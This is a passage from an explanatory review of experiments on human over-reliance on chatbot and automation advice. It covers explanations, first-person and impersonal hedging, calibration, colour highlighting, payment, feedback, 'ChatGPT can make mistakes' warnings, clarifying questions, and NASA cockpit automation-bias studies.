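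On law school admission questions, explanations helped people even when the AI's answer was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with 62.5 percent of the correct ones and recovered from 27.5 percent of the wrong ones. With explanations written by a language model, they agreed with 89.2 percent and recovered from 47.5 percent. This is consistent with the idea that explanations help when they make answers easier to check, because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it and readers can check each step of an explanation against the text. But explanations by human experts helped less, with a recovery rate of 36.2 percent, and the effort of checking doesn't obviously explain why.

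The full working in the engineering-exam experiment fits less well. Most participants could not check it, so it should have had the same effect as extra words and raised acceptance of wrong answers. Instead, acceptance of wrong answers did not change, and acceptance of correct answers rose by nearly 15 points. People may be able to tell that working is bad even when they can't find the error. When they rated the working unhelpful, they accepted only 36 percent of the answers, and two thirds of their judgments were right.

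In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, researching GPT-4's answers online raised people's confidence in both right and wrong answers, though less in the wrong ones. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same subjects. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, free to check whatever they liked. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. Half of the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had suggested they look into, which didn't help. They got 73 percent right, compared with 74 percent for the other half. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73 percent.

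Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. A long answer contains many claims, most of which may be true even if the conclusion is wrong. Someone who looks up two or three of them and finds them correct will trust the whole answer more without having checked the part that is wrong. Experts judged that only about 40 percent of GPT-4's suggested questions would have led a non-expert in a useful direction. Making an answer easier to check therefore helps little unless people can also see more easily which part needs checking.

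## Are wrong answers accepted less often when the chatbot expresses doubt?

In most of the experiments below, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot expressed doubt. Doubt can show people which answers need checking, but it also leads them to reject some correct ones, so it improves their decisions only if enough of the doubted answers are wrong.

### Forms of doubt

Researchers have tested expressing doubt through words, numbers and colour. The wording can be in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("it's not clear, but"). The numbers are usually percentages, like the certainty scores in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. Colour can mark one doubtful figure or phrase in a longer reply.

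A well-calibrated signal matches how often the answers are right. If a chatbot labels 100 answers "70 percent sure", about 70 of them should be correct. But a chatbot that is right 70 percent of the time could put that label on every answer and be perfectly calibrated, and the label wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. A useful signal also has to discriminate, which means showing more doubt on wrong answers than on right ones. The statistics chatbot's hedges didn't discriminate, because it hedged every reply.

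### Medical questions

Some of the researchers behind the Theta experiment had already tested doubt expressed in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) used words instead of numbers because even experts often misread numerical uncertainty. They asked American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory or with a single quick search. One group of 114 people had no AI. Three other groups saw answers, with links, from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". Everyone could use any other source.

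The answers, including the errors, came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. The researchers picked eight questions, four that Copilot got right and four that it got wrong. A control group of 104 people saw the answers with no expressions of doubt. A second group of 92 saw half the answers open with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", in place of "Yes" or "No". A third group of 94 saw half the answers open with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The software chose which answers to hedge at random, so doubt was no more likely to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one.

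| | No AI | AI, no doubt | AI, first-person doubt | AI, impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct final answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Reported searching the web themselves | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less and answered more accurately. Impersonal doubt also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. Even with first-person doubt, people did no better than those without AI. The AI was wrong half the time, and people also seem to have used its answers in place of searching, which nearly everyone without AI did.

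Expressions of doubt led some people to search the web themselves. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own search for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others, but they didn't open the AI's links more often when the answer was hedged. In the impersonal group, people spent about 23 seconds longer on a question when the answer was hedged.

These figures leave out 252 of the 656 people who finished the experiment. Kim and colleagues excluded some because different accounts had submitted identical written comments, and others because they failed an attention check. The remaining participants may have been more willing than most people to act on a chatbot's expression of doubt.

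### Why did first-person doubt work better?

Kim and colleagues also analysed right and wrong answers separately. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so its results are less certain. The questions had only two options, so anyone who got a question wrong after wrong advice had accepted that advice.

| | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 88.5% | 67.0% |
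| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Within each group, impersonal doubt lowered acceptance of the wrong answers it was attached to by 15 points, compared with 8 for first-person doubt. The first-person group still did better overall because its members were also more careful with answers that carried no doubt. They accepted 56 percent of the wrong ones, while the control group accepted 67 percent. The impersonal group treated answers that carried no doubt almost exactly as the control group did.

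This may be because the two groups interpreted the doubt differently. Asked why the system had expressed doubt, 21 percent of the first-person group blamed the AI's limits, compared with 7 percent of the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. People who blame the AI have more reason to be wary of its next answer than people who blame the question. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future, averaging 2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 in the control group and 3.36 in the impersonal group.

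Kim and colleagues offer another explanation, that first-person messages involve the reader more. They cite marketing research in which hedges such as "I feel like" were more persuasive than ones such as "It feels like". Both explanations could be true.

However, first-person doubt may not be better than the other kind. Only first-person doubt differed significantly from the control, but the two kinds did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. The clearest difference between them was in participants' willingness to use the system again.

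### The cost of doubting right answers

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. When it expresses no doubt, people accept 90 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Doubt lowers both rates by 30 points, to 60 and 50 percent. The chatbot expresses doubt about 200 of its answers.

A chatbot might give 1,000 answers, get 200 of them wrong, and express doubt about 200. If the doubt falls mostly on wrong answers, it might cover 150 wrong answers and 50 right ones. If it falls evenly, it covers 40 wrong answers and 160 right ones.

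| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Doubt mostly on wrong answers | 115 | 95 | 210 |
| Doubt spread evenly | 148 | 128 | 276 |

In the first case, doubt keeps people from accepting a wrong answer 45 times and leads them to reject a right one 15 times. In the second, it keeps them from accepting a wrong answer 12 times and leads them to reject a right one 48 times. People see the same amount of doubt in both cases and react to it in the same way.

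If doubt lowers acceptance of wrong answers by *a* and acceptance of right answers by *b*, it reduces the total number of mistakes only when the share of hedged answers that are wrong is greater than *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*). In the example, *a* and *b* are equal, so more than half of the hedged answers must be wrong for doubt to reduce mistakes.

In the medical experiment, people could check the chatbot's answers, so doubt lowered their acceptance of right answers less than of wrong ones. First-person doubt lowered acceptance by 3 points on right answers and about 8 on wrong ones, so it reduces mistakes only when more than about 26 percent of the hedged answers are wrong. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 43 percent. Both thresholds are rough because they rest on small differences between estimates. Half of the hedged answers in the experiment were wrong, so even randomly placed doubt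 helped. If a chatbot that was wrong 5 percent of the time expressed the same doubt at random, only 5 percent of its hedged answers would be wrong, and people would make more mistakes than with no doubt.

The rule treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, but often they aren't. Accepting a wrong dose may be far worse than spending five minutes confirming a correct one. When there are more than two options, someone who rejects a wrong answer may still choose another wrong one, so doubt prevents fewer mistakes than the rule implies.

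### Plain statements sound certain

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined how often chatbots expressed doubt and how people interpreted it. In the second half of 2023, they put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Only 5 percent of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt when the researchers simply asked the question. When they asked the models to include one or the other, the answers contained more confident phrases than hedges.

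The models' phrases were somewhat informative. Confident answers were right 53 percent of the time and hedged answers 32 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Since 68 percent of hedged answers were wrong, the hedges would pass the test in the previous section. But the questions were hard for these models, and nearly half of the confident answers were wrong too.

Zhou and colleagues invented a game to see how people read the phrases. In it, an AI agent called Marvin answered questions about capital cities that few people know, such as Palau's. Twenty-five participants saw only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90 percent of the time. After hedged openings, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time. They also relied on plain openings such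 as "The answer is" nearly 90 percent of the time, so expressing no doubt had much the same effect as claiming to be sure.

Three more groups of 25 then played 50 rounds, this time seeing Marvin's full answers and learning after each round whether they had chosen well. Participants earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up.

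- In one group, Marvin was always confident when right and doubtful when wrong. Players made the correct choice 97 percent of the time.
- In another, Marvin was confident about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly 76 percent of the time in those rounds and 86 percent in the remaining 30, although Marvin's phrases were fully reliable by then.
- In the third, Marvin was doubtful about five right answers in the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly 66 percent of the time early on, but 98 percent later.

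Players recovered from the chatbot's misplaced doubt but not fully from its misplaced confidence. Those who had seen confident errors also relied on hedged answers more often than people in the first study did (9 percent versus 3 percent), perhaps because they no longer saw much difference between hedged and confident phrases. The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to filter out careless ones, which makes all these scores look better.

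People clearly understand what a hedge means, but acting on it takes effort, and the game also required less effort than the medical experiment. Players only had to choose the option to look the answer up, while participants in the medical experiment had to do the search themselves, and they did so for only about a third of hedged answers.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. In the medical experiment, expressing doubt did not change how honest or competent people found the system overall, although a few participants thought it had hedged to appear thoughtful or to avoid blame.

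### What models know and what readers think they know

To express doubt mainly about its wrong answers, a chatbot needs some way of predicting which answers are wrong. Language models can do this to a degree, because they assign a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities tend to be higher for correct answers. But readers normally see only the text, not the probabilities.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probabilities that language models gave their own answers with people's estimates of whether those answers were correct. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on exam questions, and GPT-4o mini on trivia. Participants read the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's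 own probability was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time, while participants' estimates were higher for it only about 59 to 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50. Most of the information in the model's probabilities was therefore missing from its prose.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only about half right. People who expected the models to do as well as usual would have overestimated them even if they read the explanations carefully.

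In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The wording strongly affected people's confidence that the answer was correct. They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers that had an expression of certainty but no explanation. But longer explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

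Steyvers and colleagues had assigned the wording regardless of the model's own probability. To simulate wording that matched it, they then analyzed only the cases in which the two happened to agree. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. The simulation may understate the benefit of matched wording, because nobody in the experiment saw it consistently, and players in the Marvin game learned to use reliable phrases almost perfectly with practice.

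Matching the chatbot's wording to its confidence has limited benefit, though. Even a reader who knew the model's exact probabilities would rank the wrong answer above the right one in about a quarter of pairs containing one of each. The wording also helps only if people have another way to find the answer. On the exam questions, participants gave the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

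### Colouring the doubtful parts

In their second car-buying experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues used colour to show people which figures to check. They recruited 120 workers, who made three choices between pairs of SUVs with a tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. A second group saw a measurement highlighted in red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. A third group saw those figures highlighted in red and the rest in green.

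The first two choices were easy, and all three groups did well. On the third, the tool's first reply often contained a wrong measurement, which it marked as doubtful for the two groups that saw coloured highlighting. In the plain-text group, 26 percent chose the right car, compared with 53 percent of the group with red highlighting and 58 percent of the group with both colours.

Colour highlighting worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who began by asking the tool to compare both cars at once, 15 of 31 in the highlighting groups asked a meaningful follow-up question on the third choice, compared with 5 of 24 on the second choice, when the figures were right. In the plain-text group, 2 of 19 asked a follow-up on either choice.

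Asking again was more useful in this experiment than it might be with an ordinary chatbot, which may repeat its error. The researchers had given GPT-3 the true measurements for everything except the first question of the third choice, so a second question usually produced the right figure. The red highlighting also fell mostly on wrong figures, so the experiment shows what well-placed doubt can do but little about how false alarms affect people. Even so, more than 40 percent of people with highlighting chose the wrong car.

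Later experiments under less favourable conditions had disappointing results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, highlighting uncertain passages had the smallest effect on reliance of the three changes made to the model's replies. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared expressing doubt at three levels of detail. Marking doubt on individual tokens (words or word fragments) made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting errors. Expressing doubt about the answer as a whole lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Expressing doubt about the relationships stated in an answer also lowered their confidence, but it led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's uncertainty information instead of checking for themselves.

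One likely reason for the difference is that a token's probability measures how predictable a word is, which is only loosely related to whether a claim is true. A model may give "large" a low probability because "big" would fit just as well, yet give a false date a high one. In the car experiment, the researchers looked only at numbers, where an improbable token is more likely to be a mistake. People may also assume that unmarked text is safe to trust, just as Marvin's players took plain statements to be certain. If so, highlighting a few words would make the rest of the reply more believable.

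### Do current chatbots express doubt?

Chatbot makers have had some reason to avoid expressions of doubt. Companies commonly train chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Zhou and colleagues examined an openly available reward model and found that it gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The people whose comparisons it was trained on had disfavoured hedged text only slightly, with hedges appearing in 5.0 percent of the replies they rejected and 4.5 percent of those they chose. Models trained with human feedback used more confident phrases than hedges, while models trained without it did the opposite.

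Ibrahim and colleagues write that current models still cannot reliably express uncertainty. The studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. Researchers have better tools for checking the claim. *MetaFaith* (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate how decisive a phrase sounds, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67. Such ratings let researchers compare the wording of thousands of replies with the models' underlying confidence.

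As chatbots become more accurate, it matters more which answers they express doubt about. When a chatbot got half of a set of questions wrong, almost any answer it hedged was likely to be wrong. A chatbot that gets one question in 50 wrong has to be much better at identifying its own mistakes, because if it hedged just 2 percent of its right answers, it would give nearly as many false alarms as wrong answers.

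## Do payment, feedback or warnings make people reject wrong answers?

Researchers have tried to make people more careful, without changing the chatbot's replies, by paying them for correct answers, telling them after each question whether they were right, and warning them that the chatbot makes mistakes. Payment made people slightly less likely to accept wrong answers. Feedback had a larger effect, but it mainly taught people how much to rely on a particular advisor and did little to help them judge individual answers. General warnings had little or no effect.

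### Ten cents an answer

Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants for accuracy on the film questions in Studies 2 to 4. These participants earned $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money for "I don't know". In Studies 3 and 4, a reminder of these rules appeared with every question. Each cell of the table gives the figure for unpaid participants first, then the figure for paid ones.

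| Study | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| 3 | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| 4 | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

Payment raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points among people with AI, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in any of the three studies. Even so, paid people with AI got only a little over half as many questions right as paid people without it.

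Some of the gain may have come from asking the chatbot less often. Paid participants asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. But in Study 4 the advice appeared automatically and accuracy still doubled, so some paid participants must have seen the wrong answer and rejected it. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked answers up elsewhere. Doing so seems unlikely to explain much of the gain, because payment did not raise accuracy in Studies 3 and 4 among people without AI, who had the same reason to look things up.

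Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The data did not support the prediction. In Study 3, payment raised the share of declined questions by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it, but the difference between these increases was well within chance in all three studies.

The payment rule helps explain why so few people with AI declined to answer. Answering pays off on average only if the answer has a better than even chance of being right. In Study 2, paid participants rated their confidence at 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. Someone who is 74 percent sure would expect to gain by answering, so the penalty gave people who believed the chatbot little reason to decline. At the rates in the table, a paid participant with AI in Study 2 would have lost about 38 cents over the six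 questions, close to the value of the £0.30 base payment, compared with about 8 cents for one without AI.

These studies can't show whether payment made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The advice was nearly always wrong, so someone who distrusted everything the chatbot wrote would have scored as well as someone who judged each answer carefully. The amounts were also small, and a larger penalty might have had more effect.

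### Payment and feedback together

Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback in their third experiment. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. The software also told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither these rewards nor feedback. As in the time-limit experiment, everyone worked on one puzzle without the chat window. Frequent users are again people who opened the chat at least twice.

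| | Neither | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Followed correct advice, if they opened the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice, if they opened the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Frequent users: correct with correct advice | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| Frequent users: correct with wrong advice | 26.8% | 40.6% |

People with payment and feedback rejected wrong advice twice as often as people without them, and followed correct advice slightly more. Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while their overall tendency to accept advice (c) changed little, from −1.0 to −0.8. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence that people had started to deliberate again.

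However, people's accuracy on the puzzles without the chatbot also rose by 22 points, about as much as the rate at which they rejected wrong advice. Someone who has solved a puzzle can recognise a wrong answer to it without knowing anything about the chatbot. Payment gave people a reason to work harder, and feedback probably taught them that the obvious answer was wrong. A person who answers "24 days" to the lily pad puzzle and learns that it is wrong will be more careful with the next puzzle, with or without a chatbot.

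The results give little sign that payment and feedback made people harder to mislead on puzzles they were able to solve. Among frequent users with no payment or feedback, accuracy with wrong advice was 26.8 percent, compared with 42.4 percent for people without the chatbot. With payment and feedback, the figures were 40.6 and 64.2 percent. In both cases, wrong advice appears to have made frequent users fail about 37 percent of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved. The match is partly luck, because frequent users chose to rely on the chatbot and each person attempted only one puzzle without it.

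Participants rated their confidence in each answer before learning whether it was right. Their ratings averaged 82 out of 100 with the chat window and 78 without it, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Payment and feedback did not reliably change this.

The same people received both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Payment had only a small effect on the film questions, which suggests that feedback did more. However, people can solve the lily-pad puzzle by trying harder, but they can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they have never seen, so payment alone might have worked better on the puzzles than on the film questions. To separate the effects of payment and feedback, researchers would need two more groups, one with only payment and one with only feedback.

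### Seeing an advisor get things wrong

Jones and colleagues tested feedback without payment in their first two experiments, where the advisor built up a record over four conversations and then opposed the student's answer in a fifth. The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 did not.

The researchers wanted the lesson to be as memorable as possible, so for the first four questions they chose two that each student had gotten right and two that the student had gotten wrong, all answered with great confidence (91 percent on average in Experiment 1). A student could therefore discover that an advisor had been right about something the student had felt sure was false. The table shows how many students switched to the advisor's answer on the last question.

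| Advisor's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who got feedback learned from the advisor's record. The always-wrong advisor persuaded 56 percent of the students who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35 percent in the fourth. For the always-right advisor, the figure rose from 80 to 95 percent over the same conversations. But on the last question, the always-wrong advisor persuaded 61 percent, compared with a chance baseline of about 40 percent. Jones and colleagues suggest this happened because students were unsure of the last question, and unsure people are easier to sway.

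Without feedback, students followed an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times. They switched about as often as students did with feedback and an always-right advisor, which suggests that people start out with high trust in a chatbot and lose it only when they see evidence against it. Jones and colleagues had expected trust to start low and grow.

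Students without feedback had some clues about how reliable their advisor was. On the first four questions, the always-right advisor persuaded 83 percent of those who disagreed with it and the always-wrong advisor persuaded 53 percent, so students resisted false arguments more when they felt sure of their own answer. At the end, they also rated the always-right advisor as making fewer errors, 3.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.0 for the always-wrong one, but they didn't act on these clues on the last question.

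The design may understate what people can learn without feedback. In earlier experiments with other kinds of advice, people sometimes identified poor advisors on their own, partly by noticing whether an advisor agreed with answers they already felt sure of. That clue didn't help in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, because each student's confident answers were wrong half the time and the advisor disagreed with half of them. It would be more useful to someone whose confident beliefs are mostly correct.

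Feedback made students more or less willing to follow an advisor depending on its record, but it did not measurably improve their ability to tell the advisor's right answers from its wrong ones. On the last question in Experiment 1, advisors persuaded 82 percent of students when arguing for a false answer and 76 percent when arguing for a true one, a difference well within chance. Students' accuracy on that question was 51 percent before the conversation and 47 percent after.

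A good record can also make a later error more convincing. On the last question of Experiment 1, an advisor that had always been right until then argued for a false answer and persuaded 96 percent of students, although this group had only 24 students. Experiment 3 gives better evidence because the researchers assigned feedback at random and the advisor gave every student a wrong answer on the last question, which students had felt sure about. The table covers the students who had conversations.

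| Advisor's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback more than halved the bad advisor's influence, but it made people much more likely to accept a wrong answer from the good one. If a chatbot is usually right and people regularly see its answers confirmed, they will probably follow it more, including when it is wrong.

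### General warnings

Everyone who talked to an advisor in the first two experiments had read a warning that it might not always be correct and that they should think critically. In the group without feedback, about nine in ten still followed the advisor on the last question. There was no group without the warning, so its effect is unknown.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared a warning with no warning. Its 400 online participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, then answered again. Accuracy earned a small bonus at both stages. One group saw the advice unaltered, and a second saw it followed by a reminder "to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The other two groups saw the versions described earlier,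 one with uncertain words highlighted and one that left the answer implicit.

The table shows the LSAT results for people whose first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Advice | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| With the reminder | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
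| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Only the reminder helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice without making them more reluctant to follow advice overall. People who saw it also gained less confidence when they followed wrong advice than when they followed correct advice, which wasn't true of the other groups.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. On the LSAT questions, the ratio used to measure appropriate reliance improved significantly with the reminder (p = .04), but that was the only significant improvement in 12 such comparisons across both tasks, and it rests on just two questions.

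On the jars, the reminder seems only to have lowered acceptance of the chatbot's estimates, whether or not they were better than people's own. The share of people who took over its estimate almost completely fell from 47 to 39 percent when the estimate was better than their own, and from 32 to 21 percent when it wasn't. Leaving the answer implicit had a larger effect of the same kind, as people had to do the final sum themselves and many ignored the advice instead. The share who moved at all towards a better estimate fell from 91 to 67 percent, and towards a worse one from 85 to 57 percent.

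One plausible reason for the difference between the tasks is that people could follow the reminder to verify answers in only one of them. They could check an LSAT argument against the question, but they couldn't count the hidden beans in a photograph, so the only way to be careful there was to trust the number less.

### Warnings in class and in the clinic

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tried a similar reminder with 199 computer science students at a Canadian university. The students answered a difficult question about databases, then revised their answer with a tutor built on GPT-4. For about half of them, the tutor ended each reply by asking them to check its accuracy. The researchers had not planted any errors, but the tutor handled the question badly. After using it, students' marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers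 rose.

Students who saw the reminder lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't see it (p = .06). They also changed slightly fewer answers, 1.04 compared with 1.26, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The reminder may have made students a little less willing to change anything, which would have protected their marks because the tutor's advice mostly hurt. The experiment therefore doesn't show that students recognised the errors. Bo and colleagues did find that students who saw the reminder wrote longer messages to the tutor, which may mean they were thinking harder about what to ask. In their comments, students said they would rather have a tutor guaranteed to be reliable than have to check it themselves.

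The best-known warning is the one ChatGPT shows its users. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, showed it prominently to about half of 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two possible diagnoses in each of three cases, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the one they had not chosen. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent without it.

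The data don't fully support the title, because the margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubled them. Students also rarely changed their diagnosis, which left little for a warning to reduce. Kıyak and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning couldn't lower their trust further. They had also written each case to fit both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice conflicted with the students' diagnoses without being plainly wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether a warning helps people reject a wrong answer.

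A warning can even lead people to ask the system for more help. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief had 252 seventh-grade students in Tokyo practise algebra with a cartoon fox as their tutor. Some students read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others read only that they should read its messages carefully. The fox made no mistakes in either version. Students who had read the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, and both groups made about the same number of errors. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned students may have doubted the fox's feedback and wanted clarification, or become less sure of themselves.

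Longer training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received correct ones. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped.

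### Telling people where to look

A warning on every answer, like the statistics chatbot's constant hedging, helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it prompts them to check everything. If a chatbot is right 19 times out of 20, people who check will usually find nothing wrong and will probably stop checking. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* raises this problem of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore repeated warnings, and suggests warning them only where errors are especially likely.

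A specific warning avoids this problem if most of the answers it flags are wrong, as with the red highlighting in the car-buying experiment and the failed tests in the Auckland programming course.

Specific warnings are less useful when they point to the wrong place. On the LSAT questions, highlighting was more specific than the reminder but helped people less in telling right answers from wrong ones, probably because the highlighted words weren't necessarily where the reasoning failed. None of these experiments compared a warning that pointed to the actual error with a general warning on the same questions, so the evidence for specific warnings comes from comparing different tasks.

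### When the chatbot asks questions first

Some chatbot features have the opposite effect of a warning, because they make people feel that they don't need to check. *Is That Clear?* (November 2026) tested one of these, the clarifying question. Its 180 participants worked through everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock, renting an apartment or booking a group dinner. Each scenario came with three fixed requirements, and two of the three responses each person saw broke one of them. In the smart-lock scenario, for example, the response might propose installation in two weeks when the instructions required it in one. Participants could catch the error by comparing the response with the list of requirements beside it.

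The researchers chose this kind of error after a pilot with 21 people. Six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error that participants could find only by opening a source.

In the main experiment, half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves. The questions made people accept more responses, both right and wrong, and read them less carefully. Participants who answered the questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81 for the others, and decided faster whether to use it. They felt that the assistant understood them better and were more satisfied with it, but their general trust in it was no higher.

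Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the responses matched the preferences that people had just stated. People in the other group received options chosen at random, so they had more reason to ask for changes. But this difference can't explain why people overlooked errors more often in the parts of a response that the questions had covered. Participants pointed out 23 percent of the errors in those parts in their written requests, compared with 37 percent of errors elsewhere.

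Afterwards, the researchers explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said they hadn't noticed it accepted the faulty paragraph 92 percent of the time, and those who had only suspected a problem accepted it 90 percent of the time. Those who said they had noticed the specific error still accepted the paragraph 24 percent of the time. Some of them may have decided that the requirement didn't matter to them, and others may have recognised the error only after it was explained.

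## Are errors from language models adopted more often than errors from earlier decision aids?

Experiments so far don't show that people adopt errors from language models more often than errors from earlier decision aids. Decades ago, researchers planted errors in cockpit messages and in computer readings of heart traces, and people accepted many of them. Reported adoption was 80 percent on Shaw and Nave's puzzles and 20 percent in a large reanalysis of mostly older systems, but much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Measured on the same scale, some of the older aids misled people about as often as chatbots have. The best reason to think chatbots are worse is that they can argue back when a user disagrees.

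### A simulated cockpit with a faulty aid

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied automation bias in the late 1990s with Kathleen Mosier and other colleagues. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a particular button when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on the map.

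Half of the students also had an automated aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid gave six false instructions, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red when it wasn't. It also gave no message for six events that needed a response.

Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, or 65 percent. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students without an aid.

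Skitka gives no commission-error rate for the students without an aid, because they had no instructions to follow, but her averages imply that they got almost all of those six events right. They responded correctly to 83.7 of the 100 events. That total includes 71.9 of the 88 ordinary events and 5.8 of the six unannounced ones, which leaves 6 correct responses for the other six. The false instructions therefore caused nearly all of the 65 percent commission-error rate. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 events right.

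The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were correct 82 percent of the time when the actual figure was 94 percent. Students who thought it gave more bad instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44).

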